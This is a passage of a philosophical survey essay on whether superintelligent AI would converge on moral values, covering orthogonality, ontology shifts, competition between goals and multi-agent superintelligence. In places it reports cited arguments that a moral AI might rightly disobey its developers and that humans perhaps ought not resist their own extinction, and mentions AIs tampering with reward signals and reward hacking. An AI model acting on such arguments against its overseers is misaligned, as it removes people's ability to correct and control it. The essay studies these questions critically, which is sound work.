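Dung answers that sensitivity to moral considerations is an ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants. He also points out that reinforcement learning can make a system very good at collecting almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly because this earned points. But those programs were narrow, and Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Railton's evidence has the opposite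 limitation, because it comes from a single kind of brain.

Chatbots that give sensible moral advice are weak evidence that greater intelligence leads to moral conduct, since developers train them to give such advice. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. He thinks current language models fail the first condition because they merely predict the next word. That reason is poor, since systems of this kind now produce original mathematical proofs. But his conditions do describe useful evidence, which would be a model reaching moral conclusions that its training didn't supply and then acting on them.

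### Making a complex goal coherent

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal rather than from objective moral truths. The goal "maximise paperclips", for example, leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never be used because all the paper has been turned into paperclips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

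Petersen uses coherence to explain how a mind could learn a final goal, which seems impossible. Learning means correcting something by a standard, and if a machine corrects its paperclip goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was presumably its real goal all along. Yet when Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, he seems to have learned something about what is worth wanting, and not just a better way to get what he always wanted. Petersen thinks people fill in their vague aims by looking for a version that fits with their other aims and their beliefs. The demand for a good fit can guide this process without itself being a goal.

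A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman, Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she'll be horrified when the day comes, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense is more like two agents in conflict than one agent with odd tastes.

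It is often unclear what counts as a software agent's future self. Bostrom counts such agents by their goals, so everything that shares a goal over time belongs to one "teleological thread". A coherent machine would therefore cooperate with any successor that carried on its goal. Petersen also extends the thread back to the human designers who gave the machine its goal. The machine should therefore consider what they wanted, which was presumably paperclips that people could use.

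The machine's designer might have built it for revenge, but her goals also grew out of other people's. Petersen thinks the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and theirs, so it would end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere. He thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the designers' goals to everyone's. A machine could give its own goal far more weight than a stranger's even if no sharp line separates the two, just as noon is brighter than midnight although no sharp line separates day from night. Knowing where a goal came from also isn't a reason to serve its source. People understand that evolution shaped sexual desire through reproduction, yet they use contraception. Coherence alone doesn't lead to kindness, as Petersen acknowledges by citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula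 who wants as much suffering as possible.

There is also a good reply to the claim that machines must revise their final goals to learn them. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. As the machine learns about the person who wrote the description, its beliefs about the goal change, but the goal doesn't. Such a machine would be impartial only if the described values required impartiality.

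Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he admitted that his argument didn't cover a machine with a goal simple enough to write down exactly. He later called the comfort it offered "pretty cold". Even so, his argument gives reason to think that a machine with a vague, learned goal would be less single-minded than the paperclip maximiser.

### Feeling what other minds feel

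The philosopher David Pearce thinks that indifference to suffering is a kind of ignorance. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he argues that this is true even of sociopaths, who know that their victims suffer but not what the suffering is like. Similarly, someone who has never been in pain could learn every fact about nerves and screaming without knowing what pain is like.

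Pearce's model for fuller knowledge is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch themselves. What he calls a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have a far more powerful version and would understand each person's experiences better than that person does. If it felt their pain as its own, it couldn't casually hurt them. It would also see that the world doesn't revolve around any one mind. Pearce thinks the feeling that it revolves around oneself is a delusion that evolution favoured because it helped animals reproduce. He considers nearly everyone a bit like a sociopath and believes greater intelligence would cure this.

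In a comment on Pearce's essay, Gordon Worley objects that this way of understanding others may be peculiar to humans. People seem to model other minds partly with the same machinery they use to model themselves. A superintelligence might predict people by some other method, and then nothing would make it feel what they feel. A reply to Worley says that such a machine could take over the world but wouldn't count as full-spectrum, because it wouldn't understand every subjective point of view.

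That reply saves the argument but makes it much less reassuring. Pearce accepts that an unfeeling machine could fill the world with pleasure or misery without any insight into what it was doing. His conclusion applies to only one kind of superintelligence, and he doesn't show that developers will build that kind or that it would win a contest with the unfeeling kind.

Even a machine that felt everyone's pain might not help them. It would have a reason to make the feeling stop, but it could do that by curing the pain, by killing the sufferer or by switching off its own empathy, much as people sometimes look away from distress they find unbearable. Pearce also needs the claim that a fully informed mind would give equal weight to every experience, wherever it occurred, and feeling another's pain doesn't prove that substantial moral principle.

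### Moral facts and mathematical facts

Another defence of convergence compares ethics with mathematics. People discovered that there are infinitely many primes by reasoning, not observation, and a machine capable of taking over the world would certainly know a lot of mathematics. If reasoning can discover abstract truths of that kind, the argument goes, it can discover moral ones too. Most people who think about the man who ignores future Tuesdays can see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. On this view, a much better thinker should be able to see that paperclips aren't worth more than people, and a fully rational one would then stop making them. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly concludes that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree about values.

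Of the three arguments, this one best explains how a machine could acquire a moral belief that nobody gave it. It also means sceptics have to explain why a mind that reasons well about everything else would fail at ethics.

Sceptics can answer that we have ways to detect mathematical errors that we lack for moral ones. A false theorem eventually contradicts the rest of mathematics, and a false calculation can make a bridge collapse. The coherent Caligula's values involve no contradiction, and they don't make his practical calculations fail. A mind that got better at removing inconsistencies might therefore end up with a fully consistent version of whatever moral outlook it started with. Defenders will say that a mind can also recognise new truths directly through reasoning, as we seem to in the Tuesday case. Perhaps it can, but people who share this intuition also share a human upbringing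 and a dislike of pain, so their agreement isn't much evidence about minds in general.

The comparison with mathematical knowledge also doesn't explain why knowing what is right would motivate a mind to do it. Knowing that there are infinitely many primes doesn't make anyone want to do anything. If moral knowledge does motivate, it differs from mathematical knowledge in the respect that matters most to whether intelligence leads to moral conduct.

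### Whether intelligence includes reflection on goals

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for danger from AI depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They are willing to accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

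The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it, which includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which Bostrom describes as skill at finding the means to an end. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier carrying out an order, whereas a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle.

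If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find the second one hard to believe, because people with general intelligence do revise their goals. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the danger is harder to explain. A Go program has no information about anything beyond the board, so it won't rob a bank to bribe its opponent. To become dangerous, it would have to think about the wider world, and then it seems arbitrary to suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

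Häggström replies that the machine could consider whether something matters more than Go, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and reject both ideas because it was clever. Its only criterion for judging whether one goal is better than another is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge by which goal led to more paperclips.

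This answers the charge of ambiguity. A machine could be so good at finding means to its goal that it threatens everyone, and could even examine that goal, without finding a reason to change it. But the answer assumes that the machine has one fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that switched would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. He later conceded that this reasoning is somewhat circular, since the Moral Realism Tall Order, if true, would make such a stable goal impossible.

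In his early paper, Bostrom expects a friendly superintelligence to protect its friendliness, just as a paperclip maximiser would protect its own goal, but he applies this reasoning only to agents with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have many competing drives and may not have a top goal at all, which could be why they sometimes talk themselves into new values. Today's language models don't have a written top goal either. If a superintelligence is like them in this way, Müller and Cannon's expectation that it would rethink its aims becomes more plausible, though its new aims might not be more moral.

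### Where changing goals come to rest

Häggström offers a helpful way to compare these views, which he credits to Armstrong. Picture a space in which each point is a possible final goal. As a machine reflects, its goal may move through the space, and a resting point is a goal at which the movement stops. In symbols, if reflection turns a goal g into R(g), a resting point is a goal for which

R(g) = g

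The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine would keep most goals it could be given, as a ball stays wherever someone puts it on a flat table. The Moral Realism Tall Order implies that a machine would end up with the correct morality whatever goals it started with, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. It is also possible that no goal is stable, and a machine's goals would never settle.

Häggström thinks the possibilities in between deserve attention. If the surface were like an egg box, with a limited number of hollows, developers couldn't give a machine just any lasting goal, but they could influence which hollow it rolled into. Their main job would be to find out which hollows were good and start the machine close enough to one of them. Petersen's argument fits this picture fairly well, since coherence might rule out many goals while leaving both an impartial one and Caligula's.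 Even the correct morality might have several hollows if some choices were equally good.

Partial moral agreement could be very valuable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about how humanity might reach a very good future, distinguishes full moral convergence from partial convergence combined with trade, and presents the second as more promising. Agents with similar but not identical values might have enough in common to strike a bargain.

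However, convergence on the correct morality would make people safe only if it happened early enough. A machine might be certain to get there eventually and still do terrible things before then. If it has to be far more intelligent than people before it sees that paperclips are worthless, it could become powerful enough to harm people first.

### Moral conduct that does not favour people

Even if all three premises are true and convergence happens in time, people might not like the result. Häggström recounts that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, considers the possibility that the correct morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine that acted on it would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains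 are far from that arrangement, so the machine would turn their atoms into hedonium too.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way while the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, becomes hedonium. It gives up very little by utilitarian standards, but a strict utilitarian would still refuse it, because converting the Milky Way too would produce more pleasure. So the compromise is available only if people can choose the machine's values, which they can't do if every sufficiently intelligent machine does what morality requires.

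Pearce says that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be no more likely to favour humans than to favour "Aryans", and he doubts that a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form. It might rebuild each person as a blissful "smart angel", which he wouldn't count as harm. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion. They note that such an extinction might not harm anyone, and they doubt that "risk" would be the right word for it. Dung says that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.

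Most moral theories are less demanding than hedonistic utilitarianism, and many give people rights that a machine couldn't override to increase pleasure. But even moderate theories could require large sacrifices if, for example, farmed animals or future digital minds mattered as much as people do. *Against Coercion* says that a genuine moral agent would follow the objectively correct values whether or not its designers wanted it to. A company that relied on moral convergence to make its AI safe would therefore have to accept that the AI might disobey it and might be right to do so.

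## The view that values change as understanding grows

As a mind learns, its values could change without getting any closer to the correct morality or to ours. People who expect this agree with the orthogonality thesis that intelligence doesn't lead every mind to the same goals. But they doubt that a mind could come to understand vastly more about the world and still want exactly what it wanted at the start.

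The AI researcher Jessica Taylor calls this position the obliqueness thesis. On a graph of intelligence against goals, the orthogonality thesis puts the two at right angles, while full convergence would merge them into a single diagonal. Taylor thinks the truth is in between and guesses that it is much nearer the diagonal, though she admits it isn't clear what the angle would measure.

### Beliefs and values that don't come apart

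Taylor denies that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which get more accurate with learning, and values, which stay the same. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader could keep offering it these swaps until it ran out of pennies. A cleverer agent would notice this and give up one of the three preferences, so becoming more intelligent would change what it wants. But intelligence alone wouldn't determine which preference to give up. One such agent might end up liking tea best and another cocoa, and both would be consistent.

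In a complicated world, keeping all one's preferences consistent takes an enormous amount of computation, so no mind with limited computing power starts out with fully consistent preferences. A defender of the orthogonality thesis could reply that an agent with inconsistent preferences doesn't have a final goal yet, and that the thesis applies only once it does. The thesis would then survive the objection, but it would have little relevance to people, or to an AI whose preferences are still becoming consistent.

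Taylor also argues that behaviour doesn't show where an agent's beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 and counts getting wet as a loss of 2, while Ben thinks the chance is 0.1 and counts it as a loss of 10. The expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is the same for both:

0.5 × 2 = 0.1 × 10 = 1

They will therefore make the same choice. Taylor rightly considers this a weaker argument. If a forecast convinced them both that rain was certain, Ben would pay five times as much as Ann to stay dry. An observer can often distinguish beliefs from values by watching a long enough series of choices, but not from a single choice.

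Thinking also changes values by showing that some distinctions are arbitrary. Someone who cares about their own survival might believe that being the same person means having the same atoms. Carbon atoms of the same type are physically indistinguishable, so learning some physics would probably change what they wanted to preserve.

### An agent told to protect souls

In this debate, an ontology is the set of basic things that a mind takes the world to contain, and an ontology shift is a change in that set. Suppose programmers who believe in souls build an agent and tell it to protect souls. In the agent's first model of the world, every living human has one soul, which makes them conscious, holds their memories and character, and lets them choose between right and wrong. Later the agent learns physics and neuroscience, and finds no single thing that does all of this.

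The mind could protect whatever in its new model most closely matches what it originally valued, but there are several candidates, and it would behave very differently depending on which one it chose.

| What "soul" now means | Person in a permanent coma | Software copy of a person | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Unprotected | Protected, if conscious | Protected |
| Memories and character | Protected only while the brain stores them | Perhaps just a spare | Perhaps protected a little |
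| Ability to make moral choices | Unprotected | Protected | Unprotected |
| A living human body | Protected | Unprotected | Unprotected |

The agent's old goal can't settle the matter, because in the old model these things always went together.

The agent could instead conclude that it has nothing to protect. Every plan would then protect zero souls, so all plans would tie, and any other goal the agent had would determine its choice.

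It could also keep a sliver of belief in the old theory. If it still gives the theory a probability of 0.001, then a plan that would protect ten souls if the theory were true beats one that would protect five:

0.001 × 10 > 0.001 × 5

The agent would go on ranking its plans much as before. This comes closest to keeping the goal, but the agent would devote itself to a world it is almost certain doesn't exist. It would also have to choose, with very little evidence, between versions of the old theory, some of which recommend saving lives and others baptism.

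A less drastic option is to use the new physics to make predictions and the old concept to make choices. People do something similar when they learn that bodies are collections of particles but still think in terms of friends and headaches. The compromise works until the agent meets a case the old concept doesn't cover, such as the software copy. The agent could ask its makers what they meant, but they may never have thought about software copies either, and following their answer would preserve the original goal only if that goal had always been to do what they meant.

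LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* uses loss of religious faith as its human example. Former believers may have to rebuild their preferences to fit a new picture of the world, and they don't all end up with the same preferences.

### Translating a goal into a new model

Ideally, an agent would have a systematic way to carry its goal over. One proposal comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent matches each state in its new model to the states in its old model that behave most like it, then values the new state according to its matches:

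U′(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) · U(t)

Here s is a state in the new model, t runs over the states in the old one, P(t | s) is how strongly the procedure matches s to t, and U(t) is the value the agent put on t.

In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five squares. The procedure matches the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent goes there, as almost anyone would expect. The new middle square has no obvious counterpart, and the procedure splits it about evenly between the two old middle squares.

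The result is less satisfying if the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. Using the matches that de Blanc reports, the fourth of the five squares would score 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would move to the fourth. That is correct if its makers wanted it next to the right-hand end, but not if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. These were the same square in the old corridor, just as consciousness and moral choice always belonged to the same soul.

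He describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. An agent whose goal was about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, could avoid the problem because its inputs stay the same when its theories change. But its makers care about the world rather than the signal, and an agent that cared only about the signal might learn to tamper with it.

The standard advice is to change values as little as possible. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares values to observations in astronomy. The theory that the Earth goes round the Sun explains why the Sun appears to rise each morning, but it gives no reason to expect the sky to look different. New physics should likewise leave ordinary values unchanged by default. The soul-protecting agent would therefore keep preventing murders, which is sensible, but the advice doesn't cover what to do about copies.

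Even a goal that sounds precise can need reinterpreting when a mind's basic concepts change, which is called an ontology shift. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make diamonds. If its concept of a carbon atom changed, it would have to work out again what counts as a diamond. Some goals survive these shifts much better than others. People could still make paperclips after quantum mechanics changed their understanding of matter, whereas the concept of a soul did not hold up as understanding grew. Ontology shifts show that a mind can't always keep its goal unchanged, but they don't show that every narrow goal will be lost.

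### Competition between goals

The philosopher Nick Land goes further than Taylor and thinks values change in a particular direction. He expects agents to come to want Bostrom's instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, for their own sake, and thinks the strongest of these desires is for more intelligence.

In Land's version of the story about Gandhi and the pill, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thinks refusing it makes no sense, because a better mind would be better at working out what to do. But Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer pill or spending a few years thinking about which changes he would accept.

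*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by a writer who posts as lumpenspace, turns Land's idea into an argument about competition. It grants that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that superintelligence needn't be kind, but argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to beat those with a fixed, narrow goal.

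According to the essay, a narrow goal is a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser would have to learn enough science and strategy to defeat everyone else, and keep its concept of a paperclip coherent every time its basic categories for understanding the world changed. It would have to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. It would have to do all this while defending itself against rivals that pursued general ability directly.

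Even a tiny cost could matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and one grows by 2% per cycle while the paperclip maximiser grows by 1.9%. After 1,000 cycles, the first agent has about 2.7 times as much as the second. After 10,000 cycles, the ratio is

(1.02 / 1.019)^10,000 ≈ 18,000

The usual reply appeals to instrumental convergence. A paperclip maximiser would do science and gather resources just as its rivals did, and put off making paperclips. The essay accepts that an agent can pursue intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but says this doesn't settle which motives would survive long reflection and repeated changes in the basic concepts the agent uses to understand the world.

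That answer doesn't establish how large the burden is, and the argument depends on it. An agent that postpones making paperclips mostly has to remember that it wants them, which may take almost no effort. Loving intelligence for its own sake could easily be a greater burden. Mathematics has endless branches, most of which won't help to win a war, and a paperclip maximiser would study only the useful ones. Competition favours agents that put their resources into whatever helps them win, and it isn't obvious that they need to enjoy it.

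Winning may not take much intelligence. A reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and suggested that huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves easily and adopt each other's techniques might outcompete a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could easily change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This reply is right about ants but doesn't address programs, which could adapt much faster.

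The essay's best evidence is that human drives seem to have broadened as people learned to think. Evolution gave humans an urge to explore the next valley, and they ended up mapping the radiation left over from the Big Bang. But the essay also lists people who ruin their lives over chess, and these people look more like intelligent agents with a narrow goal.

To the author's credit, the essay lists observations that would count against it:

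- increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major ontology shifts;
- self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general interest in keeping options open;
- agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments;
- reflection doesn't tend to unsettle parochial goals in people or AIs;
- a singleton, which could escape competition, locks in a narrow goal before selection has time to work.

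Researchers could start testing the claim about contests now, in simulated worlds. The other claims are harder to judge. For example, today's language models don't have a literal target like "make paperclips", so it is unclear what keeping such a target would look like. One reader who broadly agreed with the essay still had trouble making its argument concrete enough to bet on.

### Goals mixed into skills

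Letting goals and abilities mix saves computing power, so engineers also have an ordinary reason to do it. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge considers whether an AI could switch between goals while running, rather than whether someone could build an AI with any given goal. An AI whose world model, planner and reward function are separate could do this easily. Its operators would swap in a new reward function, and the planner would find new plans.

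But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so many systems trained by reinforcement learning learn directly which actions tend to earn reward. They are like a taxi driver who knows the way to the airport by habit but has never seen a map, and so is quick on that route but not much use to someone who wants to go elsewhere. Some systems learn only the facts about the world that are relevant to their reward, so they lack the knowledge they would need for another goal.

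Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and Millidge agreed that his idea needed a different name. Another commenter noted that models trained to predict text are more flexible, since they can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have.

Millidge's point supports Taylor's claim that beliefs and values can't be cleanly separated, but it poses a problem for Land's view. If a system's goal is spread across all its skills and knowledge, changing the goal might mean relearning nearly everything, which could make a bad goal harder to remove.

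### Knowledge and values that evolved together

The case that understanding and values mix is strongest in living things. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both predicting that the berry may be poisonous and rejecting it. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. The bitter taste stands in for natural selection, which would otherwise have killed the animal when it ate a poisonous berry. Evolution added more of these mechanisms, including pain, curiosity and a sense of fairness, and animals' capacity to learn developed alongside their needs.

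Heylighen thinks any real intelligence needs values like these to tell it what to ignore. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

possible sequences, more than there are particles in the observable universe. The world outside chess has far more possibilities still. A mind that first built a neutral model of everything and then checked every plan against one fixed goal would never get round to acting.

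Language models didn't evolve to survive, and he says they have only "acquired preferences", not inherent values. But they learn knowledge and values from the same human texts. He says a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in ordinary writing makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

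The account of animals is convincing, but only part of it carries over to trained systems. A mind needs some sense of what is relevant, but relevance depends on the goal. A burglar and a fire inspector can walk through the same house and notice different things, and neither is overwhelmed. Chess programs learn which moves tend to win without learning anything about kindness. The need to ignore most of the world therefore doesn't favour human values over any others.

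Language models start with a roughly human sense of relevance. But human writing includes crime novels and histories of massacres, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue those too. Reinforcement learning then adds a preference for whatever earns reward. Heylighen himself discusses reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing the intended job. A system that gained most of its abilities through reinforcement learning would develop its knowledge and values together, as an animal does, but those values could still be terrible. He says the same process produced selfishness and a drive to dominate in animals.

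### Changed values that leave people out

Even if intelligence reshapes values, the new values may not include concern for people. The April essay says a real superintelligence might be "dangerous, cold, and utterly indifferent to whether we survive". Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, expects that a machine too rigid to rethink paperclips would also be too rigid to understand people properly, so people could probably stop it. The dangerous machines would first drift to some other goal, which might be weirdly alien.

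The essay suggests that a future without people at its centre could still contain understanding and beauty, and so needn't be worthless. That may be right, but the argument about competition doesn't support it, because success in a competition doesn't make a goal good.

Obliqueness changes the task of building a safe AI less than it might seem to. If superintelligences could end up with different values, their starting values still matter a great deal. Taylor compares the task to steering a boat in a current, where ignoring the current or giving up on steering would be a mistake.

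Obliqueness makes it harder to say what preserving human values would mean, because people's basic concepts will change too. Someone who believes in one vote per person will have to decide what counts as a person once a voter can make a million copies of themselves. An AI limited to people's present concepts couldn't answer that question for them, and one that developed those concepts further might reach an answer that most people alive today would reject.

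## The view that superintelligence will be a society of many agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect billions of people to work with a far larger number of AI agents, and intelligence to grow "like a city". They think the usual picture, in which one enormous mind improves itself until nothing can match it, is "almost certainly wrong". Most arguments about superintelligence concern what a single mind would want, but how a collective superintelligence treated people would depend on how its members dealt with each other as well as on what each of them wanted.

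### The argument from history

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds rather than from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Language models learned from the written record of all this, so Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to be social too. They see a hint of it in single models, whose reasoning can resemble an argument between several people.

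People tend to overestimate what they know on their own. In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera), Agüera y Arcas describes a study in which most people, including some regular cyclists, couldn't correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go. He concludes that humanity is already superintelligent as a collective, while individual humans are only "smart-ish".

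He also calls AI a "major evolutionary transition", a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, things that could reproduce alone become parts of a larger thing that reproduces only as a whole. The parts specialise, and new ways of storing and passing on information support the whole. The biologists' 1995 list of eight transitions includes the origins of chromosomes, sex, animals, insect colonies and human language.

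The list is weak evidence that superintelligence will be a society of many agents. Most of the eight transitions changed how living things reproduce or store genes, and only language was clearly a leap in intelligence. A transition can also produce something much more unified than a society. An animal's cells descend from free-living ones, but they now live or die together, and the animal has one brain. Someone using this pattern to predict AI's future could just as easily conclude that many agents will fuse into one.

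The primate example doesn't fit the argument well either. The usual evidence is that species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Even if social life caused this, the result was a better brain in each individual.

People also had fewer ways to increase intelligence than AI developers have. A human brain can't grow much, dies with its owner, and passes on what it knows slowly, so people became cleverer mainly by organising. Engineers can enlarge a model or copy it with everything it has learned. A single language model can already answer questions about hunting, plumbing and bicycles that would once have taken several specialists. Agüera y Arcas sees such models as human collective intelligence in compressed form. If he is right, one system can hold knowledge that took a whole society to discover. History makes it plausible that superintelligence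 could come from many agents working together, but it doesn't show that this is the only or most likely route.

Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who think intelligence is one capacity that every system has to some degree, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities, each specific to a setting. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, so pluralists see no sense in ranking ants against other navigators. Realists tend to see superintelligence as the main danger from AI and look for one solution, while pluralists expect different dangers in different fields.

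Evans and colleagues lean towards pluralism about intelligence, calling it "high-dimensional and relational". But even if intelligence consists of many capacities, one machine could have them all, just as one phone contains a camera, a map and a torch. Pluralism therefore doesn't imply that there will be many agents.

### A group that can do what no member can

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a more cautious version called the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, human-level general ability may appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills before any single agent has it.

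For example, four agents could work together to produce a financial report. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. It asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to work out the trends. Agent A then combines everything into a report. None of the agents could have written the report alone, and the next task might involve a different group.

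The reasons to expect such networks are mostly economic. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best model became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost less. Shared standards let agents find and use each other's skills. The main ones include the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, both governed by the Linux Foundation according to *Positive Alignment* (2026). A better coordinating program could suddenly turn a loose network into a general intelligence. People might not notice straight away, because the usual tests examine one system at a time.

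The hypothesis depends on single agents having large gaps in their abilities, and those gaps are closing. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models could manage only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. By November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. One model with search and coding tools can now fill all four roles in the financial example.

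Genewein and colleagues also observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial. The "specialists" may be one general model with different instructions, and such groups gain mainly by working in parallel. Dividing a job among copies of the same model gets it done faster but doesn't bring in different outlooks.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) had already suggested that superintelligence need not be an agent. He describes a collection of AI services so comprehensive that it includes the service of developing new services. People could ask it for an agent, but the collection could do its work without being one.

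Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another text, and then stops. It might know more psychology, history and chemistry than any human, because such knowledge improves translations, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Protecting itself or gathering resources would make it worse at the job. Drexler therefore finds hope in the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligence could have translating one page as its only goal.

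Drexler also separates developing AI from using it. A translation system can work without the tools that built it, and the system that builds translators also has a limited job. AI could then improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself. Even if every service were a perfectly rational agent, the whole collection needn't pursue one goal.

The AI of 2026 partly matches this description. Companies sell it as a service, developers use it for much of the work of building AI, and a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. But a few general models provide most of the services, and the same model can translate a letter, write software and help build its successor. People have also wanted agents. Evans and colleagues mention OpenClaw, a platform for agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network where agents interact.

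Drexler expected people to want some systems that plan and act, but he doubted that agents able to transform themselves without limit would add much to a world that already had good services. Today's agents can't freely rewrite themselves, so they don't refute this. However, they make his translation example less reassuring. A translator is safe largely because its task is small and short, whereas developers now give agents long projects and let them decide how to carry them out.

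Drexler concedes that good services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build. Organisations that used perfectly obedient services might also pursue power and resources as eagerly as a paperclip maximiser would. He thinks the way people choose to use AI may be a harder problem than the goals of AI systems, which he considers fairly tractable.

### Three possible societies

Genewein and colleagues sketch three forms a society of superintelligences could take, but don't try to work out how people would thrive in any of them. In each form, something different determines how the society behaves, so one should look for its "values" in a different place.

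The society might be a huge population of near-identical copies that constantly share what they learn. Its values would be those of its members, who would all start with the original's values and flaws. If minds are counted by their goals, such a society is close to a single mind. People would still have to get that one mind right, so a society of copies loses much of the safety that having many agents might provide.

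In a market of very different specialists, the values would lie mostly in the rules. The members might want different things, but their actions would depend on what customers paid for, what the law forbade and who had to pay for damage. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safe agents would lose out because safety checks take time and computing power. Suppose a careful agent charges 11 cents for a job and a careless one charges 10. If customers can't tell them apart, they'll hire the careless one, even if they would pay the extra cent for safety. A certificate that customers trusted could lead them to hire the careful agent without changing anyone's values.

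*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the third sketch, in which minds live in a computed world with its own inventions and fashions, and need the physical world mainly for computing power. Death might matter very little there because anyone could restore a backup, so a rule against killing could mean something quite different.

People outside the society could follow events for a while by recording them and playing them back in slow motion, but the playback would fall further behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so they might learn nothing even from a complete record. They couldn't inspect the inhabitants' motives or rules, so they would have to judge the society by its behaviour as a whole.

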